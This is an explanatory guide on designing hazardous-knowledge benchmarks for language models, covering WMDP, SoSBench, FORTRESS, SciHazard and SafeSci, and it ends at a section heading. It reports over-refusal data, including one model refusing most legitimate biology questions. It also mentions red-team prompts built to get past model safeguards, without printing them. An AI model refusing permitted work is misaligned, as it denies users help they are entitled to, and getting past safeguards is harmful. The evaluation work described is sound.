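# Building a multi-domain test set of hazardous-knowledge questions for comparing language models

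## Deciding what the test set is to measure

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, draft documents and write software. Researchers compare these models with test sets, or benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for marking the replies. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 of them, on subjects from grammar to law.

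A few test sets cover hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, which means it also has legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher, for instance, may need the same facts as an attacker. The builder of a test set therefore cannot judge a model solely by whether it has this knowledge.

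Developers, government institutes and outside researchers all use the results. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses the risks of advanced AI models in seven areas, including cyber offence and biological and chemical risks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that the institute has run since November 2023. Many such tests stay private, which leaves researchers elsewhere with little to work on. In response, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions are proxies because they ask about less sensitive knowledge that tends to go with the dangerous knowledge itself.

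### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A builder first has to choose between two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model knows or can do, and a higher score means more knowledge. A safeguard test measures whether a model withholds harmful help when someone asks for it. It mainly checks for refusals, which are replies that decline to give the substance of what the user asked for.

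A refusal is scored differently in a capability test than in a safeguard test. For example, a model might respond to the harmless question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" with "I can't help with that." In a capability test, the answer key (the list of answers that the test set counts as correct) contains "Mercury", so the refusal scores zero, just as "Venus" would. If astronomy were dangerous and the question were in a safeguard test, the refusal would get full marks and "Mercury" would count as a failure.

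Averaging the capability and safeguard scores therefore gives a meaningless number. Suppose one model answers every question correctly and another refuses every question. The first scores 100% for capability and 0% for safeguards, the second scores 0% and 100%, and both average 50%. Reversing the capability scale, so that less knowledge counts as safer, does not help. The model that refuses everything would then score 100% on both tests because its refusals would count twice, even though neither test had measured what it knows.

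Averaging refusal and accuracy into one score can hide large differences between models. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and reported separate results for legitimate questions about safety, which a model should answer correctly, and risky requests, which it should refuse. Grok-4.1-reasoning had the highest refusal score, 0.65, but an accuracy of only 0.45. Intern-S1, an open model built for science, had a refusal score of 0.31 and an accuracy of 0.76. Their averages would be almost the same, at 0.55 and about 0.54.

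The biology results are more extreme. Grok-4.1-reasoning refused all the risky biology requests, but it also refused 89% of the legitimate biology questions, and its accuracy on those was 0.09. Blind guessing among four options would score 0.25, so a lack of knowledge poorly explains the result. Because refusals can also lower a capability score, readers need the number of refusals to interpret it.

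Some organisations combine scores anyway. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, publishes a dashboard that averages six tests into one Risk Index from 0 to 100 (CAIS, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). On all six, at least, a lower score means a safer model. But there is reason to doubt single numbers like this. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) combined four safety benchmarks across six models and estimated how reliably the composite would tell the models apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That range runs from useless to very good, and Gringras concludes that the composite cannot support decisions about releasing a model.

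The literature sometimes confuses the two kinds of test. WMDP scores accuracy, which makes it a capability test. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes it as useful for monitoring dual-use knowledge but not for testing safeguards. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that WMDP's questions are harmless by design and so cannot directly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Yet SafeSci's comparison table lists WMDP under "risk", the heading for requests that a model should refuse. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) better separates the two, using WMDP to test knowledge and another benchmark, HarmBench, to test harmful behaviour.

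A safeguard test suits a concern about what a user would get from the model today, while a capability test suits a concern about what the model could reveal if its safeguards failed. The second concern was behind WMDP. Li and colleagues wanted to measure hazardous knowledge so that researchers could remove it from models altogether, a technique called unlearning.

Before writing a safeguard test, its builder must also decide which requests a model should refuse, a decision that a capability test does not require. For SafeSci, Zhu and colleagues used the working rule that a model should not refuse information available on public websites or in public datasets. The scientists they consulted still disagreed considerably about how to classify particular questions. The right reply can also depend on who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes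 149 biology prompts (texts that a user sends to a model) that models should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers.

### Multiple choice and free text

The other early choice is whether to use multiple-choice questions, where the model selects one of several answers, or free-text questions, where it writes its own reply.

Multiple-choice answers are cheap and quick to mark because a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. Li and colleagues chose four-option questions for WMDP because they wanted an automatic measure that other researchers could easily run repeatedly. However, the model only has to recognise the correct answer among the options, and it may do so through a shortcut, which is a clue in the wording or the answer options that lets a model choose correctly without the knowledge tested. Multiple-choice scores also don't show how a model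 responds to an open request. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that such scores mainly measure knowledge and do not assess refusal.

Free-text answers come closer to ordinary use. They show whether the model refuses and, if not, how much substance it gives. They can also test capability. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, asks models to write laboratory protocols and compares their performance with that of PhD-level experts. But free-text answers need grading. Most builders use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. They often give the judge a rubric, a written list of grading criteria.

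Builders disagree about whether open-ended questions are worth the trouble. Zhu and colleagues distrusted model judges, so the knowledge tests in *SafeSci* use questions with fixed answers instead. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) shared that distrust, but *SciHazard* keeps free-text answers and divides the judge's work into smaller steps that are easier to check. For a safeguard test, the second approach seems better because a fixed list of answers leaves out much of what the test needs to observe.

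*Best Practice* (2026) warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily, rather than what they wanted to know. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

The form of a question can also change the score. Gringras gave five models the same items as multiple choice and as free text, and scores on most of the benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Free text raised the score by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but lowered it by 9.2 points on a test of general knowledge. None of these items concerned weapons. Part of the gap may also come from the marking, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a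 model graded the free text. Whatever the cause, a score from one form is not comparable with a score from the other.

### The main public sets

SciSafeEval and SciSafetyBench also belong in the comparison. *SciSafeEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on scientific tasks that involve molecular, protein and genetic notation as well as ordinary language. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built SciSafetyBench to test *SafeScientist*, their AI research assistant with added safety checks. Other papers often list the set under the assistant's name, SafeScientist.

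| Set | Year | Size | Fields | Question form | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | 2024 | 3,668 questions | 3 | Multiple choice, four options | Accuracy |
| SciSafeEval, by Li and colleagues | 2024 | 31,840 questions | 4 | Free text, including scientific notation | Refusal rate |
| SafeScientist (SciSafetyBench), by Zhu and colleagues | 2025 | 240 research tasks and 120 tool tasks | 6 | Free text | Safety score of up to 5 from a model judge |
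| SoSBench, by Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | 3,000 prompts | 6 | Free text | Share of replies that violate policy |
| FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues | 2025 | 500 harmful prompts and 500 benign counterparts, public part | 3 | Free text | Risk score and over-refusal score, each from 0 to 100 |
| SafeSci, by Zhu and colleagues | 2026 | About 250,000 test questions | 7 | Mostly fixed-answer questions, plus risky requests | Accuracy and refusal rate, reported separately |
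| SciHazard, by Li and colleagues | 2026 | 2,400 hazardous and 600 benign questions | 12 | Free text | DeHarm-Score, which combines the severity of the request, refusal and the harmfulness of the reply |

A benign counterpart is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in topic or wording. It exposes over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request.

Published comparisons of these sets contain errors, so a builder should check them against the original papers. The SciHazard paper lists SafeSci as having 1.75 million questions, but 1.5 million of those are for training, not testing. It lists accuracy as SafeSci's only measure, leaving out the refusal rate. It also lists SafeScientist's 240 questions but omits its 120 tool tasks, although *SciTrace* (2026), which reuses the set, confirms both parts. SciSafeEval's size and measure in the table above come from the SciHazard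 comparison; SafeSci's comparison rounds the size to 32,000.

The largest test set is not necessarily the best. SafeSci has 250,000 questions, but Zhu and colleagues test each model on five random samples of 3,000. A larger sample reduces the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score that comes from testing a limited number of questions. It does not prevent saturation, where the best models score so near the ceiling that a test no longer separates them, or contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. FORTRESS addresses contamination with a held-out set of questions, which its builders keep private so that developers cannot train models on them.

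### What to write down first

Official guidance puts the statement of objectives before everything else. It is part of the first of three stages in the draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in January 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to settle why they are testing, define precisely what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and measure separate components separately. It wrote this advice for people choosing among existing tests, but builders face the same questions, and the papers on WMDP and FORTRESS answer them clearly enough to serve as models. A specification needs five entries:

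- Purpose. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge and checks whether unlearning has removed it. The second aim shaped the contents: Li and colleagues included mainly offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge could harm legitimate users. FORTRESS measures how well safeguards hold up against determined misuse, and what they cost in over-refusal.
- Fields, with exclusions. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. FORTRESS covers weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Knight and colleagues state that they left out offensive cyber operations, partly because they saw no objective threshold of risk for an automatic test.
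- Question form. WMDP uses multiple choice, which suits a test of knowledge. FORTRESS uses free text, since it has to observe what a model does with a request.
- Measure, including the meaning of a high score and the treatment of refusals. High accuracy on WMDP means more hazardous knowledge, though not necessarily a dangerous model. FORTRESS reports risk and over-refusal as two numbers, both better when lower. In 2025 Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, against 78.05 and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1.
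- Intended users. WMDP is for researchers who need a public test that they can run themselves. FORTRESS is for policymakers as well as researchers, and a policymaker who sees only one of its two scores could easily pick the wrong model.

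## Choosing the fields and dividing them into categories

A reader can learn little about a test set's coverage from the names of its fields. In WMDP, chemistry includes both chemical weapons and explosives. In SoSBench, it covers only substances that burn or explode easily, which excludes poisons that do neither. Li and colleagues built WMDP from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through in each field, while Jiang and colleagues built SoSBench from laws and official hazard lists. SciHazard and FORTRESS were built in much the same way as SoSBench.

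### Starting from the attacker's steps

For WMDP, academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models, then questions about what an attacker might need to know at each stage. In biology, the stages run from planning, through a repeated cycle of designing, building and testing, to release. In cybersecurity, an attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness and prepares an attack, launches it, and then keeps control of the machine. In chemistry, the attacker must obtain materials, make and purify a product, transport it and use it.

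Working through stages brings in practical knowledge that a list of dangerous substances doesn't contain. A list of baking ingredients would include flour and yeast, but it wouldn't lead anyone to ask how a baker can tell that the dough has risen enough. Li and colleagues wanted some of their biology questions to cover this kind of knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment.

A threat model also gives the builder a reason to write more questions about some stages than others. Preparing a cyberattack on a valuable target can take skilled people years, but much less skilled people can use the packaged result. Li and colleagues also expected language models to be especially helpful with this preparation, so they wrote most of their cybersecurity questions about it.

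The main drawback is that some stages are too sensitive for a public test. For the release stage in biology, Li and colleagues relied on questions about historical cases and included none about releasing agents that could cause a pandemic. They describe question areas for planning, building and testing, but none specifically for design. WMDP therefore covers the chain unevenly, with good reason. Outsiders also have to trust the experts' account of the stages because no official document exists to check it against.

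Critics of this approach say that it tests the wrong thing, because the real obstacle for a biological attacker is getting equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, that some knowledge helps people get around those obstacles, and that knowledge of a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are decent reasons to test knowledge, but they don't show that a lack of knowledge stops most attackers, and a set of questions could hardly show that.

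### Starting from laws and official lists

For SoSBench, experts collected terms from official documents for things that those documents treat as hazardous. They then added other names for the chemicals and drugs from a public database, and every prompt contains one of the resulting terms. Anyone can check the test set's coverage against the documents, and the builders don't have to argue from scratch that a subject is dangerous.

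Using official lists, Jiang and colleagues also covered fields that earlier tests had mostly ignored. Pharmacology had the highest rate of policy-violating replies for 24 of the 26 general-purpose models in their main comparison. GPT-5's rate was 42% in pharmacology, compared with 11% in biology and 12% in chemistry. Jiang and colleagues think developers have done less to make models safe in fields that previous benchmarks covered less.

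The list that SoSBench draws on for each field affects what the field contains. The chemistry terms come from a fire-safety standard written to warn emergency crews. The standard also rates danger to health, but SoSBench uses only the ratings for flammability and instability, so poisons are missing. The medicine terms come from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which isn't a list of hazards. A request that names a disease is harmful only because of what the user wants to do, such as spread false medical advice. A difference between the pharmacology and medicine scores could therefore come from the kind of request as well as from the model's safeguards.

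Jiang and colleagues tried each prompt on three small models and discarded topics on which none produced a harmful reply, even after several rewordings. This filter probably removed some of the most specialised topics from the list, because a small model may fail to give a harmful reply only because it has never learned about the subject.

For its seven fields that involve physical substances, SciHazard starts with 1,548 controlled substances taken from official sources. Language models proposed three technical obstacles that an attacker would face with each substance, and experts reviewed them. Li and colleagues then combined each pair of substance and obstacle with four stages, from acquisition to delivery, which gives 18,576 possible combinations. The whole set has 2,400 hazardous questions across all its fields, so it covers only a sample of these combinations.

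The other five fields are computer science, psychology, sociology, economics and law, which often involve no substance to regulate. For these fields, the models searched records such as cyberattack reports and studies of past financial crises for harmful scenarios, which the team again divided into four stages. This half of SciHazard is closer to a threat model than to a list. Combining lists with stages seems better than using either alone, because outsiders can check the lists and the stages add practical knowledge. However, this approach leaves much of the early work to language models.

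Knight and colleagues began FORTRESS by comparing existing classifications of AI harms, and then tied each of their ten subcategories to US and international laws and treaties on weapons, terrorism and organised crime. AIR-Bench 2024, an earlier safety test, bases its 314 risk categories on AI regulations and company policies instead. By Knight and colleagues' count, only 20 of those categories relate to US law, and not all of the 20 concern national security. Linking each subcategory to the law helps to set priorities, but they warn that it does not mean a particular reply is illegal.

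A test set based on regulatory documents shares their limits. A new danger may exist for years before a regulator lists it. Countries also regulate different things, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SoSBench mainly reflects rules from the US and international bodies.

### How many questions each category gets

WMDP has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity (54%), 1,273 on biology (35%) and 408 on chemistry (11%). Category sizes within each field vary more. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions cover finding weaknesses and preparing attacks. They are divided into four categories, the largest of which has 361 questions, while only 20 questions cover gathering information about a target. The smallest chemistry category has 15 questions.

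Uneven numbers can reflect a judgement about where the risk lies, as they do for the preparation of cyberattacks, or simply which questions were easier to write or safer to publish. Readers can't tell which from the counts alone. A score pooled over all of WMDP is mostly a cybersecurity score. GPT-4 scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity. Its average is 65.7% if every question counts equally and 67.4% if every field does. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the fields separately.

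SoSBench has 500 prompts in each of its six fields, which makes comparisons between them about equally precise and stops one field from dominating the total. But using equal numbers is also a judgement, because it makes psychology count as much as biology in the overall result, and nobody has shown that the two carry equal risk. Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal coverage, since 500 prompts cover a short list of hazards more thoroughly than a long one.

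Jiang and colleagues considered balancing types of risk, such as fraud, violence and misinformation, as well as fields. They decided against it because some combinations of field and risk hardly occur. Few real requests about chemistry involve fraud or invasion of privacy, for example, so covering every combination would have required contrived prompts. A builder usually has to choose between balancing the fields and balancing the types of risk.

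FORTRESS spreads its prompts unevenly across both domains and subcategories. It has 180 prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 on political violence and terrorism, and 188 on criminal and financial activity. The subcategories range from 87 prompts on terrorism to 9 on illegal weapons. Knight and colleagues cite the o3 model's very low risk score of 3.57 on illegal weapons as a sign of robust defences, but with only nine prompts, chance could account for much of it. They acknowledge that the set has limited coverage of some niche areas.

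### Subjects that belong to more than one field

Biochemistry is part of both biology and chemistry, so a question about how yeast makes bread rise could go under either. So could a hazardous question about toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The US statute that Knight and colleagues cite for the biological subcategory of FORTRESS covers toxins as well as biological agents, which is a reason to put toxins there. A test-set builder who followed a different law might put them under chemistry.

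Lists can make the boundaries between fields look clearer than they are. Jiang and colleagues used the same classification of diseases for three of SoSBench's fields, assigning its chapter on infections to biology, its chapter on mental disorders to psychology, and most of the other chapters to medicine. An infection that causes a mental disorder does not clearly belong to any one of these fields, but this method still puts it in one, based on its chapter.

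If a question covers two fields but is filed under only one, the other field's score leaves it out. FORTRESS deals with this by allowing a prompt to have several subcategory labels. Its three main fields add up to exactly 500 prompts, so each prompt seems to count once among the fields, though it may count several times among the subcategories. The drawback is that one harmful reply can raise the risk scores of two subcategories, so those scores are no longer independent.

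The published counts don't show how often a prompt has more than one label. The ten subcategories add up to 483, although the sum should exceed 500 if prompts can have multiple labels. Perhaps some prompts have no subcategory, or the table counts only some of the labels. A builder who gives prompts multiple labels should publish the number of distinct prompts as well as the number of labels.

Labels cannot help with subjects that nobody wrote questions about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SciHazard, despite its 12 fields, does not yet fully cover emerging areas between disciplines, such as AI-driven synthetic biology. Both starting points described above probably make such gaps more likely, since experts tend to write threat models one field at a time and regulators organise their lists similarly.

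### What to leave out on purpose

Knight and colleagues deliberately excluded offensive cyber operations from FORTRESS because there was no objective threshold of risk and because they could not separate harmful uses of these skills from legitimate ones. A company's security staff look for the same weaknesses as an intruder, so a grader who sees only the reply may be unable to tell which of them it would help. The exclusion is incomplete, since the subcategory on privacy and scams includes phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords and other private information.

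FORTRESS also leaves out harms that mainly concern the well-being of individuals or society and do not directly affect public safety. Knight and colleagues consider both exclusions important subjects for later work.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The firm relied on industry partners to identify which of these were of most concern. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. The firm intends to add these areas later.

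Starting with condemned harms makes it easier to agree on which requests a model should refuse. But the index then provides little information about contested requests, where a buyer often most needs to know how a model will behave.

The Safety Index includes offensive cyber requests, which is surprising given its stated principle. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, single out cybersecurity as a field where knowledge is often dual-use. Artificial Analysis may have specific requests in mind that no defender would make. But identifying those requests requires drawing the line that Knight and colleagues could not draw objectively. The two exclusion policies therefore reflect a disagreement about what can be judged automatically.

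### Balancing severity

A test set can cover the right fields and still consist mostly of extreme cases. For SciHazard, Li and colleagues rated questions on a five-level scale and found that 76% of SafeScientist's questions were at the top level, which they describe as catastrophic and practically infeasible scenarios. A model could do well on such a set by refusing anything that sounds catastrophic, and the test would reveal little about how it handles smaller harms that are easier to carry out. SciHazard's own questions are spread across all five levels.

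The level of a question depends on how strictly the authorities control its subject and on what the person asking seems to want. Each has four grades, and a fixed table converts the pair into a level. These are its extremes:

| Apparent aim of the question | Level if the subject is unregulated | Level if controls are strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, ethics or compliance with the rules | 1 | 1 |
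| Basic understanding | 1 | 3 |
| Improving something, with a lean towards attack | 2 | 5 |
| Explicit attack | 3 | 5 |

Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-4.6-Opus) assigned the levels by majority vote, and human experts decided only the cases where the models tied or refused. This is a weakness, particularly because all three are also among the 31 systems the paper tests. SciHazard also multiplies its harm score by the level, so moving a question from level 4 to level 5 raises the score for the same reply by a quarter.

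Li and colleagues checked the labels by asking experts to rate 360 questions from all 12 fields on the same scale. The experts agreed exactly with the models on 91.38% of the questions and differed by one level on the rest. This is good evidence that the models apply the rules much as experts would, but it doesn't show that the rules rank harms correctly, because the experts had to follow the same rules.

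Under this table, an explicit request to turn something unregulated into a weapon cannot be rated above level 3, however many people it might kill. A danger that regulators have not yet noticed would therefore be rated too low, if it were included in the set at all.

The expert check also covered only SciHazard's fields, not the older sets that the paper compares with it. One of those comparisons is open to dispute, because Jiang and colleagues present SoSBench as a set of high-hazard prompts, but it falls towards the lower levels of the SciHazard scale.

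## Writing questions that can be published safely

Publishing hazardous questions would be dangerous, especially with their answers, because an answer key to questions about making a weapon would help someone make one. Li and colleagues therefore filled WMDP with proxy questions.

### Three kinds of proxy question

Suppose a chocolate maker wants to know which rivals could copy a secret truffle, without giving away the recipe in the test. Three kinds of question would help, and they match the three kinds in WMDP:

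- Precursor questions cover knowledge that comes before the secret, such as how to melt and cool chocolate so that it sets with a shine.
- Neighbour questions cover similar knowledge that isn't secret, such as how to make another truffle whose recipe is in print.
- Component questions cover one part of the secret, such as what cream does in a filling.

Li and colleagues illustrate each kind of question with a different field. In biology, some published research is a precursor to more dangerous work. Chemistry topics often include both mild and very sensitive questions, so the experts wrote neighbour questions close to the boundary. A cyberweapon has several components, some with legitimate uses, and the experts chose those mainly useful to attackers.

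Li and colleagues interpret a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't show that the model could help, because it may still lack the reasoning ability to combine the facts.

### How experts screened WMDP

After the academics and consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. Experts from different organisations are less likely to miss the same problems, but some faulty questions still got through.

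In a separate screening for sensitive information, domain experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team immediately excluded it. This rule is cautious, but it depends on individual judgement, so other experts might have excluded different questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged the sensitivity of every question in those fields. The cybersecurity questions, which make up more than half of the set, did not get this extra check.

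Outside lawyers then helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as physical goods. This legal review can't replace the expert screening, since information that is legal to publish may still be useful to an attacker.

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 for each of its 3,668 questions. The first version that Li and colleagues announced had 4,157 questions, so some of that money paid for questions that are no longer in the set.

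Screening also weakens the measurement, because each sensitive question that the experts remove takes the set further from the knowledge they wanted to measure. It doesn't remove all the danger either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP could unintentionally serve as a roadmap for misuse, presumably because even harmless questions show which topics experts consider important.

### Whether proxies miss what matters

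The main objection to proxy questions is that a model might answer them correctly but fail on the dangerous questions they stand in for, or the reverse. The second case is worse, because a low score would then make a dangerous model look safe.

Li and colleagues tested whether their public questions were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, using 122 biology questions that they had kept private as too sensitive. They gave both the public and private biology questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after applying their unlearning method. Accuracy on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the private questions was similar to that on the public ones both before and after unlearning. They concluded that WMDP, their public test set, is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

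The result is encouraging but narrow, since it covers one model and one field. The material used for unlearning included the papers behind the public biology questions. If the private questions came from the same papers, unlearning would have affected scores on both sets even if the public questions were poor proxies for other dangerous knowledge. The test also doesn't show that, of two ordinary models, the one with the higher WMDP score would answer more of the private questions correctly. Showing that would require results from many models on both sets.

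Proxy questions may also miss dangers that appear only when a model carries out a long task from start to finish. Li and colleagues accept this and recommend other tests alongside WMDP. They suggest, for example, that biosecurity experts could more fully evaluate a model that scores above some threshold. This seems a sensible use of a test that is easy to run, but it relies on low scores being trustworthy, which the experiment with the private questions only partly supports.

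### Publishing requests that a model should refuse

A safeguard test has to include requests that the model should refuse. Proxy questions don't work for this because they are harmless and the model should answer them.

Requests without answers are safer to publish than dangerous questions with an answer key, but a detailed request may still reveal which material or obstacle matters.

Jiang and colleagues drew SoSBench's prompts only from open, unclassified material, and they share the full set only with verified researchers. Knight and colleagues also used only unclassified information for FORTRESS, but they made 500 harmful prompts public after giving their findings and data to the companies whose models they had tested. This advance notice was important because the prompts were designed to get past safeguards. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the material may help people misuse models,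 but they judged the benefit to defensive research to be greater.

### Expert writing and generation by models

The four sets differ in who wrote the questions and how much people checked them:

| Set | Writers | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | Academics and technical consultants | At least two experts per question, plus sensitivity screening |
| FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues | People experienced in testing safeguards | An independent expert reviewed each harmful prompt |
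| SoSBench, by Jiang and colleagues | A language model, starting from templates | Manual inspection at the end |
| SciHazard, by Li and colleagues | Several language models | Experts settled disputed severity ratings and checked a sample |

WMDP's expert writers were specialists in the three fields, while FORTRESS's experts were mainly specialists in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The FORTRESS writers were a small group with backgrounds ranging from medicine and cybersecurity to journalism and literature. They earned $28 to $31 an hour and wrote the prompts in less than four weeks. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that these writers lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers, which may have made the prompts less realistic.

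For SoSBench, Jiang and colleagues put the terms from official lists into templates, some taken from an older safety test and some written by people. This quickly produced a large set, but many of the prompts were repetitive or trivial, so they used GPT-4o-mini to write more varied versions. For SciHazard, Li and colleagues had several leading models use outside reference material to write questions about their combinations, each made up of a substance or scenario, an obstacle and a stage.

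Saving time is the clearest advantage of generating questions with models. Experts who graded replies to 173 scientific requests for the SciHazard paper spent an average of 1.47 hours on each one. At that rate, all 2,400 hazardous questions would take more than 3,500 hours. Grading a reply isn't the same as writing a question, but the figure shows why builders use models when they want thousands of questions.

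A large generated set may still contain many versions of the same few questions. To show that SoSBench is varied, Jiang and colleagues plotted 300 of its prompts by meaning, next to 300 from each of two older safety tests. SoSBench's prompts covered a much broader area. This is weak evidence of variety because the older tests contain little specialist science, so scientific vocabulary alone could account for much of the difference.

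Realism is harder to judge. Li and colleagues criticise earlier scientific safety tests, including SoSBench, for using templated questions with little connection to real misuse. Their method ties each question to a practical obstacle, which probably makes the questions more realistic. But it also uses a kind of template, since it combines fixed lists of substances, obstacles and stages, and a question can be technically detailed without resembling anything an attacker would ask.

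Expert-written questions seem worth paying for in a capability test, where a mistake in the answer key means correct replies are marked wrong. Generated requests are easier to justify in a safeguard test, which doesn't need a correct answer to each one, but people still have to check that the requests are harmful and make sense.

### Selection against particular models

Using models to decide which questions to keep can bias comparisons between models. The same bias would arise if a teacher tried 100 quiz questions on one pupil and kept only those the pupil got wrong. That pupil would score zero on the final quiz, and classmates who learned from the same textbook would probably do badly too. Pupils from another school might do better without knowing more.

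In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four tests of language understanding with each of 18 models, removing the questions that were easy for that model. Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all models, but the models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering. Scores fell most for models that shared a base model with the filter.

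Some of the changes in ranking may have been due to chance. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few questions can change the order. The filtered tests also contained a larger share of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so this kind of filtering can select doubtful questions as well as hard ones.

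More recent work suggests that the penalty is much smaller when more models take part. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, used stored results from a coding test to simulate groups of models choosing which tasks to keep. A model lost 4.07 percentage points by taking part in a group of 8 and 0.39 points in a group of 96. When four of the eight members came from one family, other models in that family lost about 0.66 points despite taking no part.

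Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test whose builders removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Four of those models belonged to the Llama 2 family. Among the original questions that remained, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. A later review also removed questions, so the filter may not fully explain these reversals.

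SoSBench kept prompts that drew harmful replies from small models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Its main comparison includes larger models from the same families, and the selection could make them look less safe than they are. Of these larger models, Gemma-3-27B gave policy-violating replies to 80% of the prompts, Qwen3-235B to 84% and Llama-4-Maverick to only 35%. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose families were not used in the selection, had rates of 84% and 85%, so selection doesn't explain the whole ranking. Its exact effect is unknown without scores on the unfiltered prompts.

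Knight and colleagues acknowledge that selecting prompts in this way is generally unfair when comparing models. FORTRESS's writers split the work of trying out their prompts almost evenly among developers: 19.4% on OpenAI's models, 19.4% on Anthropic's, 21.0% on Google's, 19.8% on Meta's and 20.4% on other developers'. This keeps the penalty from falling mostly on any one of the four named developers, but a developer whose models the writers never used still has an advantage.

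As a check, Knight and colleagues separately reported results for five open models that were not used to write the prompts. The models' risk scores ranged from 22.65 for Llama 3.1 405B to 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1. Knight and colleagues consider this pattern broadly consistent with the other models' results and a sign of minimal bias.

The check is only partly convincing. Two of the five models come from Meta, and the writers used other Meta models, so these two are not fully independent. The five also average about 54, compared with about 40 for the other 21 models. Selection bias alone would produce the opposite result, but the five may have weaker safeguards, which would hide any advantage they gained.

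The check does suggest that this bias is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's poor result. If selection had any effect, it should have helped DeepSeek-R1, which still had the worst score of all 26 models. Close comparisons are less certain. Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the five, scored 60.57, slightly better than the 63.35 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but a three-point penalty for OpenAI's models would explain the difference.

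Selecting questions doesn't always change how models rank. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strictly it selected generated questions about social bias, and the models' ranking stayed almost the same. But the rankings in the experiments by Phang and colleagues changed when different models were used to select the questions, which is a different test from changing how strict the selection rule is.

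Li recommends that builders name the models used for selection and report their results separately. Knight and colleagues partly do this by publishing each developer's share and a separate table for the five unused models. They also plot each developer's risk scores by whose models the writers had tested the prompts on. This is a more direct check than the five-model comparison because it can show whether a developer's models do worse on prompts that were tested on them.

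## Removing ambiguous, wrong and guessable questions

A question that is safe to publish may still measure knowledge badly. In a multiple-choice capability test, this happens mainly through three faults:

- An ambiguous question has two or more defensible answers. "What is the largest desert on Earth?" is ambiguous if the options include both the Sahara and Antarctica, because some people count only hot deserts.
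- A wrong answer key marks the right answer as a mistake, for example by giving spiders six legs.
- A shortcut gives the answer away. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ComparisonQA*, give the example of a question about where the Sydney O-Class Tram mainly ran, with Sydney among the four options.

Wrong answer keys and guessable questions distort scores in opposite directions. A wrong key marks down a model that answers correctly, so a test of hazardous knowledge understates how dangerous the model is. Shortcuts raise the scores of models that lack the knowledge, which overstates the danger. The two errors might cancel out in an average, but there is no guarantee that they will.

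### How often answer keys are wrong

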